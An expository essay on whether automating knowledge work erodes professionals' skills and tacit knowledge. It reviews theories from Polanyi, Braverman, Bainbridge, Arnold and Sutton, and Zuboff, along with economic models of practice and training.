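# Whether automating knowledge work erodes professional skill and tacit knowledge

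## What deskilling and tacit knowledge mean, and how a loss could be detected

Deskilling is the loss of skill from a job, or from the people who do it, when a machine or program takes over part of the work. For example, an accountant might have used software for seven years to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the book value of a client's buildings, machines and vehicles. She enters each purchase and its price, and the program produces the figures for the accounts and the tax return.

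Four different things may have happened in those seven years. Her employer may have found that someone with less training can now fill the post. This is deskilling of work, a change in a job so that it requires less skill, whoever holds it. Or she may have forgotten how to work out depreciation by hand, which is skill erosion, a person's loss of a skill they once had, usually through lack of practice. The junior who joined after the software arrived never learned to do it by hand. This is missed skill formation, in which a newcomer fails to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that used to teach it. Finally, the accountant may have undergone reskilling, the replacement of one skill by another, if she came to know the program's settings and the entries it mishandles as well as she once knew the tax rules.

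These outcomes can occur separately. An employer can simplify a job while the person doing it remains as capable as before, and a professional can lose skill in a job whose formal requirements have not changed. A professional who works only a few cases by hand each month may also have lost no skill, if she could still do the rest by hand.

Knowledge work, such as accounting, law, medicine, engineering and software development, relies mainly on specialised knowledge and judgement. The debate about deskilling is older than the concern about these professions. It began in the mid-1970s, after Harry Braverman argued that employers strip skill out of jobs to control them, and much of the disagreement was over what "skill" meant. As Fraser recounts in *Deskilling* (2010), Braverman's followers meant workers' control over their own work, while their opponents meant the number and level of competences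 a job requires, so both sides could be right about the same job. Grugulis, Keep and Warhurst (2004), in *Whatever happened to skill?*, report that British jobs had become more complex while employees' discretion over their tasks had declined, which one camp could read as upskilling and the other as deskilling. They add that economists tend to look for skill in the worker and sociologists in the job, and that some skill is a status that a profession or union has negotiated for its members.

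The sociologist Kenneth Spenner proposed measuring complexity and control separately, but offered no way to combine them. Fraser adds a third dimension, how much a job uses the worker's existing skills and pushes her to learn more. Fraser also suspects that, apart from exhaustion, the main reason the first debate ended around 1990 was the failure to agree on a definition.

Writers on AI have revived the word "deskilling" with new meanings. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, it means that clinicians get fewer opportunities to exercise a skill, which is a cause of skill loss rather than the loss itself. In *Deskilling dilemma*, it includes the failure to develop adaptive expertise, the ability to apply knowledge to unfamiliar cases. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, extends it to choosing thoughtlessly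 which tasks to hand to AI. Two authors can therefore agree that AI "deskills" professionals but mean different things. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, prefer "skill erosion" so that a person's loss of skill is not confused with Braverman's management strategy.

Medical writers distinguish three terms, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces to Berzin and Topol. They reserve "deskilling" for the erosion of a skill someone already has and use "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one. "Mis-skilling" means absorbing a tool's errors and mistaking the resulting faulty skill for real competence.

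### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as facts, rules or instructions, such as the depreciation rates in a tax code. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words. People usually gain it through practice and by working beside others. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

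In his 1962 paper *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi had already explained how this is possible. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. Polanyi called awareness of the acts subsidiary and awareness of the ride focal, and held that nobody can give the same thing both kinds of awareness at once. For example, a player who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. We often cannot describe the things we rely on without attending to them.

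The argument extends well beyond bodily skill, so it matters for the professions. Polanyi thought textbook lists of symptoms were useless to a medical student who had not learnt to apply them at the bedside. A doctor recognises a disease much as people recognise a face, by combining many clues without being able to name them all. As evidence, Polanyi cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but identified the wrong ones when questioned.

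Some tacit knowledge can eventually be put into words. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though a pupil still has to discover how to combine them. Even a written manual depends on tacit knowledge, because someone has to understand it and, on Polanyi's account, all understanding is tacit.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they took the trouble. For example, a senior auditor may know that one client's warehouse always rounds up its stock counts, but not have told her junior because it didn't occur to her that he needed to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) gives the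 example of a surgeon's touch. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that society. Collins's examples include the rules of language and how to ride a bicycle in traffic. A professional example would be a tax adviser's sense of how bold a reading of the law colleagues and officials will currently accept.

Real work combines relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Ganuthula and Balaraman classify a clinician's diagnostic hunch as relational knowledge. Collins would probably object, because in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he complains when one of them classifies a master craftsman's skill the same way. He argues that such a skill contains all three kinds. In the same reply, he says that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for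 collective knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge may be the kind most exposed to loss, although it is the least mysterious. Collins's first study, published in 1974, followed scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. Much of the knowledge they lacked was relational, meaning that somebody could have written it down, but they still had to get it through contact with people who had it. A tool that removes a junior's reason to ask a senior can therefore stop the junior from learning things the senior could easily have explained.

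Tacit knowledge is not safe from automation just because its owners cannot articulate it. The expert systems of the 1980s needed professionals to spell out their rules, and often failed because professionals could not. Today's systems learn from labelled scans, corrected drafts and ordinary text, so nobody has to state the rules. Language models easily handle the conventions of language, which are one of Collins's examples of collective knowledge.

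Psychologists instead distinguish declarative knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Smith, a psychologist, writes that people can often learn a fact from hearing it once, but a skill usually takes repeated and often laborious practice. On a standard account of skill learning, beginners start with declarative knowledge, following remembered instructions step by step, and practice turns it into procedural knowledge, which they can use without recalling the instructions.

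Procedural knowledge is close to tacit knowledge, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe it as a tacit ability. But the two are not identical. Whether knowledge is procedural or declarative depends on the form in which a person holds it, while whether it is tacit or explicit depends on whether they can put it into words. An accountant may run through a month-end routine without thinking and still be able to write out every step, which makes the routine procedural and explicit. The auditor's unspoken fact about the warehouse is declarative and tacit. The difference between procedural and declarative knowledge matters for testing, because a written quiz on depreciation rules mostly measures declarative knowledge, and a professional can pass it and still be unable to produce a correct set of accounts.

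### Automation and augmentation

Automation means using a tool to carry out a task in place of the worker, while augmentation means using a tool to advise or assist a worker who still carries out the task. The difference between them is small, although much of the reassurance offered to professionals depends on describing their tools as augmentation.

A depreciation spreadsheet that multiplies a purchase price by a rate the accountant has chosen automates the arithmetic but leaves the judgement to her. A program that suggests the rate for her to approve takes over some of the judgement. A more capable one picks the rate, tracks the gap between the accounting and tax figures from year to year, and fills in the form for her to sign. No step in that series marks where help turns into replacement. *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, an article on AI in medicine, likewise arranges clinical tasks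 along a continuum.

Whether software serves as an adviser or a substitute also depends on how the worker uses it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that a person can hand nearly everything to a program and still scrutinise what it does. Two accountants with the same software may therefore use it differently, one as an adviser and the other as a substitute.

### What would count as evidence of a loss

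Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with a tool, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the tool. Only unassisted performance measures retained skill directly, so anyone who wants to show that software eroded an accountant's skill has to test the accountant without it.

Good results with AI assistance don't show whether professionals' unassisted skill has declined. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. That benefits patients, but it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would read the images alone, because a good enough program produces good joint results even with a radiologist whose skill has declined. The lighter workload may even reduce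 radiologists' practice, if they don't fill the time with other reading.

Bad results with the tool are also poor evidence of lost skill. They can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output over contrary evidence, which can occur without any loss of skill. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. Those physicians might have diagnosed the same patients correctly without the advice. In accounting research, Arnold and Sutton use the related term "technology dominance" for a state in which a decision aid, rather than its user, governs the decision. A user in that state may or may not be able to decide well alone.

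While the tool works, a loss of skill does not show in ordinary business. The reports are correct, the clients are satisfied, and nobody, including the professional, needs to do the task by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by accident, during a general study of automation, at an accounting firm that had withdrawn its software. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, expects this to be the general pattern. He told *Communications of the ACM*, for its article *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

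A proper test would not wait for hindsight. It would measure unassisted performance before people start using the tool and again afterwards, and it would follow a comparison group that never got the tool. Some invented figures show why both are necessary. Suppose that accountants solve 80% of a set of depreciation cases by hand before the software arrives and 68% of an equally hard set two years later. Accountants at a firm without the software go from 80% to 76% over the same period, perhaps because the tax rules changed and everyone fell a little behind. The estimate of erosion is the difference between the two changes:

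(68 − 80) − (76 − 80) = −8 percentage points

The comparison group keeps researchers from attributing all twelve points to the software, and the first test lets them check whether the users were weaker from the start. Randomly assigning the tool would be better still, since firms that buy such software may differ from other firms in ways that also affect skill.

Few studies come close to this. Sánchez, whose literature search ran to August 2026, appraised nine main studies of AI and diagnosis. Only one measured how clinicians performed without AI after a period of routine use, and it relied on a before-and-after comparison. Sánchez classes findings from such designs as a "signal", which is a reason to investigate further rather than a demonstration of deskilling.

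The length and timing of a study also matter. Forgetting a practised skill can take months or years, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can show that people learned less with a tool or relied on it, but it can hardly show that they lost a skill they had mastered. Researchers can also mistake temporary rustiness for permanent loss if they test people as soon as the tool is removed. A second test after a week or two of practice would distinguish the two.

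A test must also measure a skill that the work still requires. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes physicians whose diagnostic skill is intact but no longer fits the diseases they have to treat, because precision medicine regroups patients by molecular markers and risk scores. These physicians would still score as fully competent on a test based on the old disease categories.

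These tests detect skill erosion, and the other outcomes need different evidence. Missed skill formation has no "before" score, because the newcomer never had the skill, so researchers need to compare beginners who trained with the tool to beginners who trained without it, with both groups working unaided after training. Missed skill formation is also easy to overlook. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a second-year medical resident whose AI-written note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. To detect reskilling, researchers have to test both the new skill and the old one. Deskilling of work is a change in the job itself, so they can establish it by studying the job's tasks and entry requirements, without testing anyone.

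### When a loss matters

Losing an obsolete skill isn't harmful in itself. Few people regret that typing has displaced cursive writing, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that maintaining an irrelevant skill takes time that could be spent on a relevant one. An accountant who can no longer calculate depreciation by hand may have sensibly used that time for more relevant skills.

Letting a tool replace a skill becomes a bad trade if the tool can fail or disappear. Pilots must fly the aircraft when the automatic systems fail, and an accounting firm must file its clients' returns even if its software supplier goes out of business. If the supplier survives, a firm that cannot do the work without its program still has a weak bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal.

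The loss of a skill also becomes harmful if the worker has to check the output, because someone who could not produce a figure will struggle to see that it is wrong. Workers have to check output far more often than software fails outright, since employers commonly justify handing a task to software by saying that a professional reviews the result. The need to check well is more pressing when the worker is legally accountable, as an accountant is for a signed return, whoever or whatever did the calculation. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told *Communications of the ACM* that people must keep some core literacy in important areas because they "must be able to account for their actions".

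The remaining condition, whether the skill supports other skills, is the hardest to judge in advance. Working out depreciation by hand is dull and clients will never pay extra for it, but it may be how an accountant learns to predict what a planned purchase will do to next year's tax bill, and clients do pay for that advice. An employer who looks only at the task the software took over will overlook that second skill.

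## Theories that predict skill loss and theories that predict its preservation

Few studies have directly tested whether people retain their skills, so much of the debate about deskilling still rests on theory. The oldest theory in regular use is about employers and has little to do with computers.

### Braverman: managers take over the planning

Harry Braverman was a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before he went into publishing. Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that employers profit from taking skill out of jobs, with or without new machines. His argument has four steps:

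1. An employer buys a worker's time and not a fixed amount of work, so the employer has to control how the worker uses that time.
2. Workers who know a job better than their manager can decide how to do it and how fast.
3. Managers can study the job, turn the workers' knowledge into rules and keep the planning for themselves.
4. People with less training can then follow the rules, for lower pay.

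Braverman called the result the separation of conception from execution. His evidence that managers can achieve it came from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in the 1880s decided for himself how fast to run the lathe, how deep to cut and when to regrind the tool. Taylor counted twelve such variables and experimented on them for twenty-six years, cutting up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each step, and his machinists then had to follow instructions. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

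Braverman expected employers to treat mental work the same way, first separating it from manual work and then subdividing it. In an accounting firm, for example, a few specialists might write the depreciation rules into a program and leave clerks to enter the invoices. Braverman's argument is mainly about the deskilling of work. An accountant who used to do both tasks still knows how, but her job no longer requires it.

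His critics replied that he had concentrated on the jobs managers broke up and neglected the ones they created in the process. Taylor's system needed planners, estimators and record-keepers. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a workshop employs 100 machinists, whose jobs rate 6 on a ten-point scale of skill. After a reorganisation it employs 60 machine operators in jobs that rate 4 and 40 planners in jobs that rate 9. The average is now:

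(60 × 4 + 40 × 9) / 100 = 6

Most of the jobs require less skill than before, but the average skill requirement has not changed. A researcher would therefore report deskilling after visiting only the shop floor but no change after surveying the whole firm.

Researchers did get such conflicting results. In *Deciphering Prometheus*, Spenner (1983) found that studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in skill, while case studies showed both upgrading and downgrading in particular parts of it. Attewell (1987) and other critics added that Braverman had overlooked workers' resistance. Even Taylor admitted that foremen found it hard to enforce his instruction cards, because the men had worked out the details for themselves for years. Paul Adler disputed Braverman's reading of Marx, on whom the argument draws. He argues in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* that Marx may have expected capitalism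 to raise skill requirements, since modern industry needs workers who are fit for varied work.

Braverman partly anticipated the point about new jobs, conceding that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicated the effect on the working population as a whole. A later defense on the economics blog Naked Capitalism, *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019), cites research by the economist David Autor on American workers without a college degree, the group closest to the one Braverman wrote about. The evidence for upskilling looks weaker for this group. Braverman's thesis may therefore still hold for factory work, but most professionals have degrees. In their case, he explains why and how employers might deskill work but does not show that they usually do.

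### Bainbridge: the operator gets no practice

In Braverman's theory, employers want less skilled workers, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried about employers who still need skilled workers and remove the skill by accident. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who supervise industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, pilots. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

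Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like the beginner. He will also struggle to remember how the plant behaves, because people readily recall only what they use often. And he has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though his own has declined.

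Skill loss may take a generation to appear. The supervisors of automated plants in the early 1980s had learned their trade on manual ones, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

She saw a similar problem in checking. Employers install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the person can, the person cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

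Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to knowledge work. She thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, and an accountant whose software fails on Monday may have until Friday to produce the figures. The accountant can look up forgotten rules in that time, but not a practised sense of which figures belong together. The argument therefore applies better to tacit knowledge than to explicit knowledge.

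An employer can also supply the missing practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, she wanted operators to practise general strategies as well. She noted that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), however, argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and redesign can also enlarge the problem they are supposed to solve. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, reports that equipment had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

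Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not a study of skill loss. The evidence she cites on manual control compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones. It doesn't follow operators after they stop practising, so it can't show how quickly they decline or whether they ever fall to a beginner's level. Her argument does imply that skill should fade fastest under the most reliable tools, which researchers could test. Where alarms are frequent, she pointed out, operators get plenty of practice during a normal day.

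### Arnold and Sutton: the program governs the decision

In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems as a way to share scarce expertise and save labour, but by the late 1990s they had almost entirely abandoned them. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, two accounting researchers, published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain this failure and to predict how such "decision aids" would affect their users. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reprints the theory's eight propositions.

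Half of the propositions are about reliance, because an aid cannot dominate a person who ignores it. Relying on an aid means incorporating its methods and output into one's own decision, to a greater or lesser degree. Arnold and Sutton thought that reliance depended on four factors: the user's experience of the task, the complexity of the task, the user's familiarity with the aid, and "cognitive fit", which is how closely the aid's way of working matches the user's. A novice relies on the aid because she has no other way to do the task, while an experienced accountant relies on it only if the task is hard, she knows the aid well, and it works through the problem much as she would.

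The consequences also depend on the user's experience. Experts who rely on an aid that matches their expertise should make better decisions than they would alone. Novices using the same aid may enter the wrong information and cannot tell when its answer is unreasonable. Over years of use, Arnold and Sutton expected experts to lose skill through disuse and novices to miss what their predecessors had learned by doing the same tasks. In their last proposition, they predicted that a profession's knowledge will grow more slowly if most of its members use such aids for a long time.

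*How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) restates the theory for professionals who have less choice, because firms increasingly require them to use the system and to justify any decision not to. The conditions for reliance then matter less, and the paper adds that they could disappear altogether. If users never become experts, they all remain novices who have to rely on the system.

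In the 2022 extension, Sutton and colleagues propose that novices put their effort into getting through the system's screens instead of thinking about the decision, and then mistake what they can do with the system for what they know. Firms make this worse when they divide a task among several people, programs and databases, because a junior who sees only fragments cannot learn how the parts are related. Experts are most at risk from systems that let them opt out of decisions or that hide the reasoning behind their recommendations.

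Sutton and colleagues consider the theory well supported, including by tests on auditors, but they are assessing their own work. They concede that the proposition about whole professions is very hard to test, because it is unclear how anyone would know a field's knowledge had stagnated. Some evidence also fits the theory's account of reliance poorly. They review a 2010 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which experienced users did not look up the information that would have shown them how the aid worked. If experts don't check how an aid works, its cognitive fit can hardly determine whether they rely on it.

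Arnold and Sutton's own research on design raises a more damaging objection. With two other researchers, they tested a system that gave users explanations suited to their level of knowledge and arranged the screen the way experts organise a problem. In early results, users began to organise their knowledge more like experts. Earlier attempts to teach through explanations had achieved only modest gains, so the finding needs to be replicated. But if a program can teach people while they work, long use does not have to deskill them, and the theory applies only to badly designed aids.

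Arnold and Sutton's proposition on deskilling covers the knowledge users lose but not the knowledge they may gain. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) cites research by Orellana in which workers lost knowledge of the task but performed well because they had gained knowledge of the system.

### Zuboff: automate or informate

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) explains how the same technology can either reduce or increase what workers know. A company that computerises a process can use the computer to replace what people did, which Zuboff called automating. The computer also produces detailed information about the process, which managers can share with workers and expect them to interpret. She called this informating. On her account, workers lose knowledge if the company only automates, and they gain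 understanding if it also informates.

One of her cases, summarised in Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (2025), was a paper mill where front-line workers had each controlled a single function before automation. Afterwards, they controlled more of the process and took over some of their managers' work, and their jobs required more skill.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that her distinction could explain why some studies of business software find deskilling and others do not. They write that knowledge is more likely to decline when no mental work replaces the manual work that the software removed. This explanation is plausible but can easily become circular, since a researcher may treat workers' loss of skill as evidence that their company "only automated." To avoid this, the researcher has to establish what information workers received, and what they had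 to do with it, before testing their skill.

Zuboff's optimism also depends on managers choosing to informate, and Braverman gave a reason to doubt that they will, because workers who understand the whole process are harder to control and replace. Even where managers do informate, workers may gain new skills without keeping their old ones. The mill workers became more capable in their new jobs, but that doesn't show that they could still have run the old mill.

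### Polanyi's paradox: what nobody can state, nobody can program

Another argument predicts that skill will be preserved even without goodwill from managers. Programming a task requires stating its rules, and Polanyi argued that professionals cannot state everything they know. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. The argument concludes that programs will take over only the parts of a job that people can spell out, and that the professionals who do the rest will keep their knowledge.

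The argument had a weakness even when all programs followed rules, because a program needs a rule that gives good results, which doesn't have to be the expert's rule. Taylor experimented on metal until he had a formula for cutting speed that worked, and he didn't need his machinists to explain how they chose a speed.

Machine learning, as noted earlier, needs no stated rules. Suppose a hospital has *n* old scans. Call the first scan *x*₁ and the radiologist's diagnosis of it *y*₁, and so on for the others. A learning program contains a formula *f* with a large set of adjustable numbers, *θ*. To train it, engineers have a computer adjust *θ* until this total is as small as possible:

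L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

Here *L* measures how far the program's answer is from the radiologist's. She supplies only her diagnoses, and if her skill shows in the pattern of her answers, the program can learn to reproduce it.

Tacit knowledge still limits automation to some extent, because nobody can train a program on judgements that were never recorded, such as an auditor's unspoken knowledge of how one client counts its stock. People may also behave in ways that old records do not reveal. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal with a program that suggests search terms for finding earlier patents. Applicants may word their claims to look unlike earlier inventions, and the program alone was unlikely to find the patent that mattered. Users who also had an expert's advice on adding terms were more likely to find it. But companies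 can fill many such gaps by recording more of what their experts do, so the gaps are weak evidence of a permanent limit on automation.

### Protecting the task and keeping the knowledge

The argument from tacitness combines two independent claims: that tacit knowledge protects a task from automation, and that workers keep their knowledge once a task is automated.

An experienced radiologist still knows how to read a scan when her hospital installs a program that can read it, even though the tacitness of her knowledge did not keep the task from being automated. Bainbridge's first generation of operators were in the same position. How long such people stay skilled depends on whether they find ways to practise, and some do so against their employer's wishes. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch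 the process to manual.

People can also lose the ability to do a task that hasn't been automated. Bainbridge wrote that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Plant designers, for example, left the diagnosis of unusual faults to operators because they couldn't automate it. The operators could still get worse at diagnosis, because they had learned how the plant behaved by doing the routine control that the computer now handled.

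Sutton and colleagues cite a newspaper interview with a travel agent who was training an AI system to do much of her job. She took comfort in what she had learned over thirty years, such as how to book breakfast at Disney World before the park opened so that parents could photograph their children at the castle without the crowds. The system may have been unable to match her knowledge for a while, but a new agent would struggle to acquire anything like it if the system handled the ordinary bookings.

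Someone who shows that AI cannot yet do a job has therefore not shown that the people in that job are keeping their skills.

### Crowston and Bolici: how the work is divided

To predict whether people lose or keep their skills, Crowston and Bolici examine how a person and an AI system divide a task. In their model, the person decides what the task requires, gives the system an input, judges the output, accepts or corrects it, and completes the task. She can use her expertise to frame the input and to judge or correct the output, but some systems leave her little to do at any of these steps.

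In the model, when experts and novices both use the system, the gap between them can shrink (a levelling effect), grow because the system multiplies the expertise people already have, or stay the same. Crowston and Bolici expect levelling when the input is preset and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, because an expert then has no opportunity to do better than a novice.

They illustrate this with a tool for customer-support agents that automatically reads the chat and suggests documents. An agent only has to decide whether a document is relevant, and novices gained far more from the tool than experienced agents. By contrast, experienced workers gained more in a study by Wang, Gao and Agarwal, in which 80 people who assign billing codes to medical records used an AI system and 468 did not. This system also read its input automatically, but some of the codes it suggested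 were wrong, and the experienced coders benefited more because they could judge the suggestions faster.

Crowston and Bolici's summary table has eleven entries, some covering more than one study. They class six as deskilling, four as maintaining skill and one as upskilling. The upskilling entry is a study by Jia and colleagues of 40 agents who sold credit cards by telephone. For half of them, an AI system made the first call and screened out people who were unlikely to buy, and the agents then handled the sale without help. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely as the worst to make a sale, because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions their training had not covered.

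This is close to the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, in which the machine does the routine work and a person does the hard part. But these agents did the hard part all day, while a plant operator might do it once a year. This suggests that keeping a skill depends more on how often people do the work left to them than on what that work is.

Crowston and Bolici also use Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to estimate roughly how much practice a tool removes. If a tool instantly does a share *p* of a job, the worker finishes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A tool that does 10% of the job makes her about 11% faster. For a programmer to finish in half the time, the tool must do at least half of what she used to do. She may then write twice as many programs and get more practice at the work she still does, but she no longer practices what the tool took over.

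The model still needs an independent test, because Crowston and Bolici developed it from the same studies they use to illustrate it. Their expectation that experts would benefit from the freedom to write their own prompts already fits the evidence poorly, because levelling still occurred where users had that freedom.

Crowston and Bolici also interpret levelling as deskilling. That is reasonable if deskilling means that the work requires less skill, since a novice with the system can now do the job. But levelling is weak evidence of skill erosion, because an expert who has lost her advantage over novices may be as able as before. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who perform well with a system are learning the task or no longer need to. They expect employers to be tempted to hire less skilled people and spend less on training them, which could leave a firm without experts when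 the work changes and requires new solutions.

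## Economic models of practice, training and expertise

Bainbridge, like Arnold and Sutton, predicted that people lose skill when a machine takes over their practice, but neither theory puts a figure on the loss. A simple rule shows what the figure would depend on. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from no study. Suppose that a professional loses a tenth of her skill each year and that practice adds up to 10 points:

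skill next year = 0.9 × skill this year + 10*p*

Here *p* is the share of full practice a worker gets. With full practice (*p* = 1), a worker at 100 loses 10 points a year and regains them, so she stays at 100. If a tool takes over 60% of the practice, *p* falls to 0.4. After five years, a veteran who started at 100 is at about 75, and a newcomer who started at 0 is at about 16, compared with 41 under full practice. In the long run both approach 40. A firm that tested only its veterans after five years would find most of their skill intact and would not learn that its newcomers had 40% of the skill their predecessors had at the same stage.

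So far the rule assumes that people learn nothing from the work they do with the tool. Suppose instead that each unit of assisted work teaches *q* times as much as unassisted work. Effective practice is then 0.4 + 0.6*q*. With *q* = 0.5, the newcomer reaches about 29 after five years and the veteran is still at about 88. With *q* = 1, using the tool does not reduce their skill. If assisted work teaches more than unassisted work, *q* is above 1 and newcomers overtake earlier generations.

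Much of the dispute about deskilling is over the size of *q*. People who expect the tool to do the thinking put it near 0, and people who expect professionals to learn from a good tool put it near 1 or higher. *q* also depends on how the tool works. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which an AI tutor preserved students' unassisted performance by withholding solutions and making them work through the problems themselves.

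The rule treats *p* as given, but employers decide how much practice to leave workers and whether to hire newcomers at all. Economists have mainly modelled these decisions.

### Which tasks the tool removes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. In the model, everyone in the occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do. People who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round.

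In this model, the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the expert tasks, people with less training can do what remains, so more of them enter the occupation and wages fall. If it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, so employment falls and wages rise.

To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had disappeared, stayed or appeared. They scored each task's expertise by the words in its description, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use rare words found mostly in one field. They then related the changes to wages and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

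Accounting clerks mostly lost tasks that required little expertise, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks mostly lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Across the 303 occupations, rising expertise requirements were also associated with higher wages and lower employment.

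If automation had simply reduced the demand for clerks, pay and employment should have fallen together. They did not, which is good evidence that the kind of task matters. But other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Average pay also rises if the lowest-paid clerks leave, even if nobody gets a raise. And because the data describe occupations, they are evidence about the deskilling of work but cannot show whether any particular clerk gained or lost skill.

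The prediction also depends on the bundle staying together. Braverman expected employers to break up such bundles, but Autor and Thompson assume that this is usually impractical.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) applies the argument to AI and concludes that it can make elite occupations harder to enter while opening others to more people. But the model takes each person's expertise as given. Accounting clerks may have learned to solve difficult problems by doing basic bookkeeping first. In that case, automating the bookkeeping would raise the pay of today's experts while removing the work that trained them.

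### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker explained why firms hesitate to pay for general skills, which are just as useful to a rival. Suppose that training a junior accountant costs her firm $50,000 more than her work brings in but raises what she produces over her later career by $120,000. The training is worthwhile overall. But once she has the skill she can leave, so the firm has to pay her close to what rivals would offer and may keep only $30,000 of the gain. It would then lose $20,000 by training her, so it won't pay for the training.

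This is an externality, a cost or benefit to people other than the one making the decision. A firm that spends less on juniors does not bear the full cost of the later shortage of seniors, because many of those seniors would have worked elsewhere.

Juniors have traditionally paid for their own training by working for less than the value of what they produce. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees cover her salary and compensate the firm for training her. If a program can review the contracts, she can no longer pay for her training with that work.

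Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. The junior has no savings and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the senior passes on knowledge gradually and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. AI makes the simplest work worthless as payment, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. Whether the career survives depends on the "expertise leverage ratio":

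output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio of a graduate's output to a novice's is above *e*, about 2.72, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. For example, if the novice produces $100 of work an hour and the graduate $300, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150 an hour to beat it, and the graduate still produces $300, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances could end the career.

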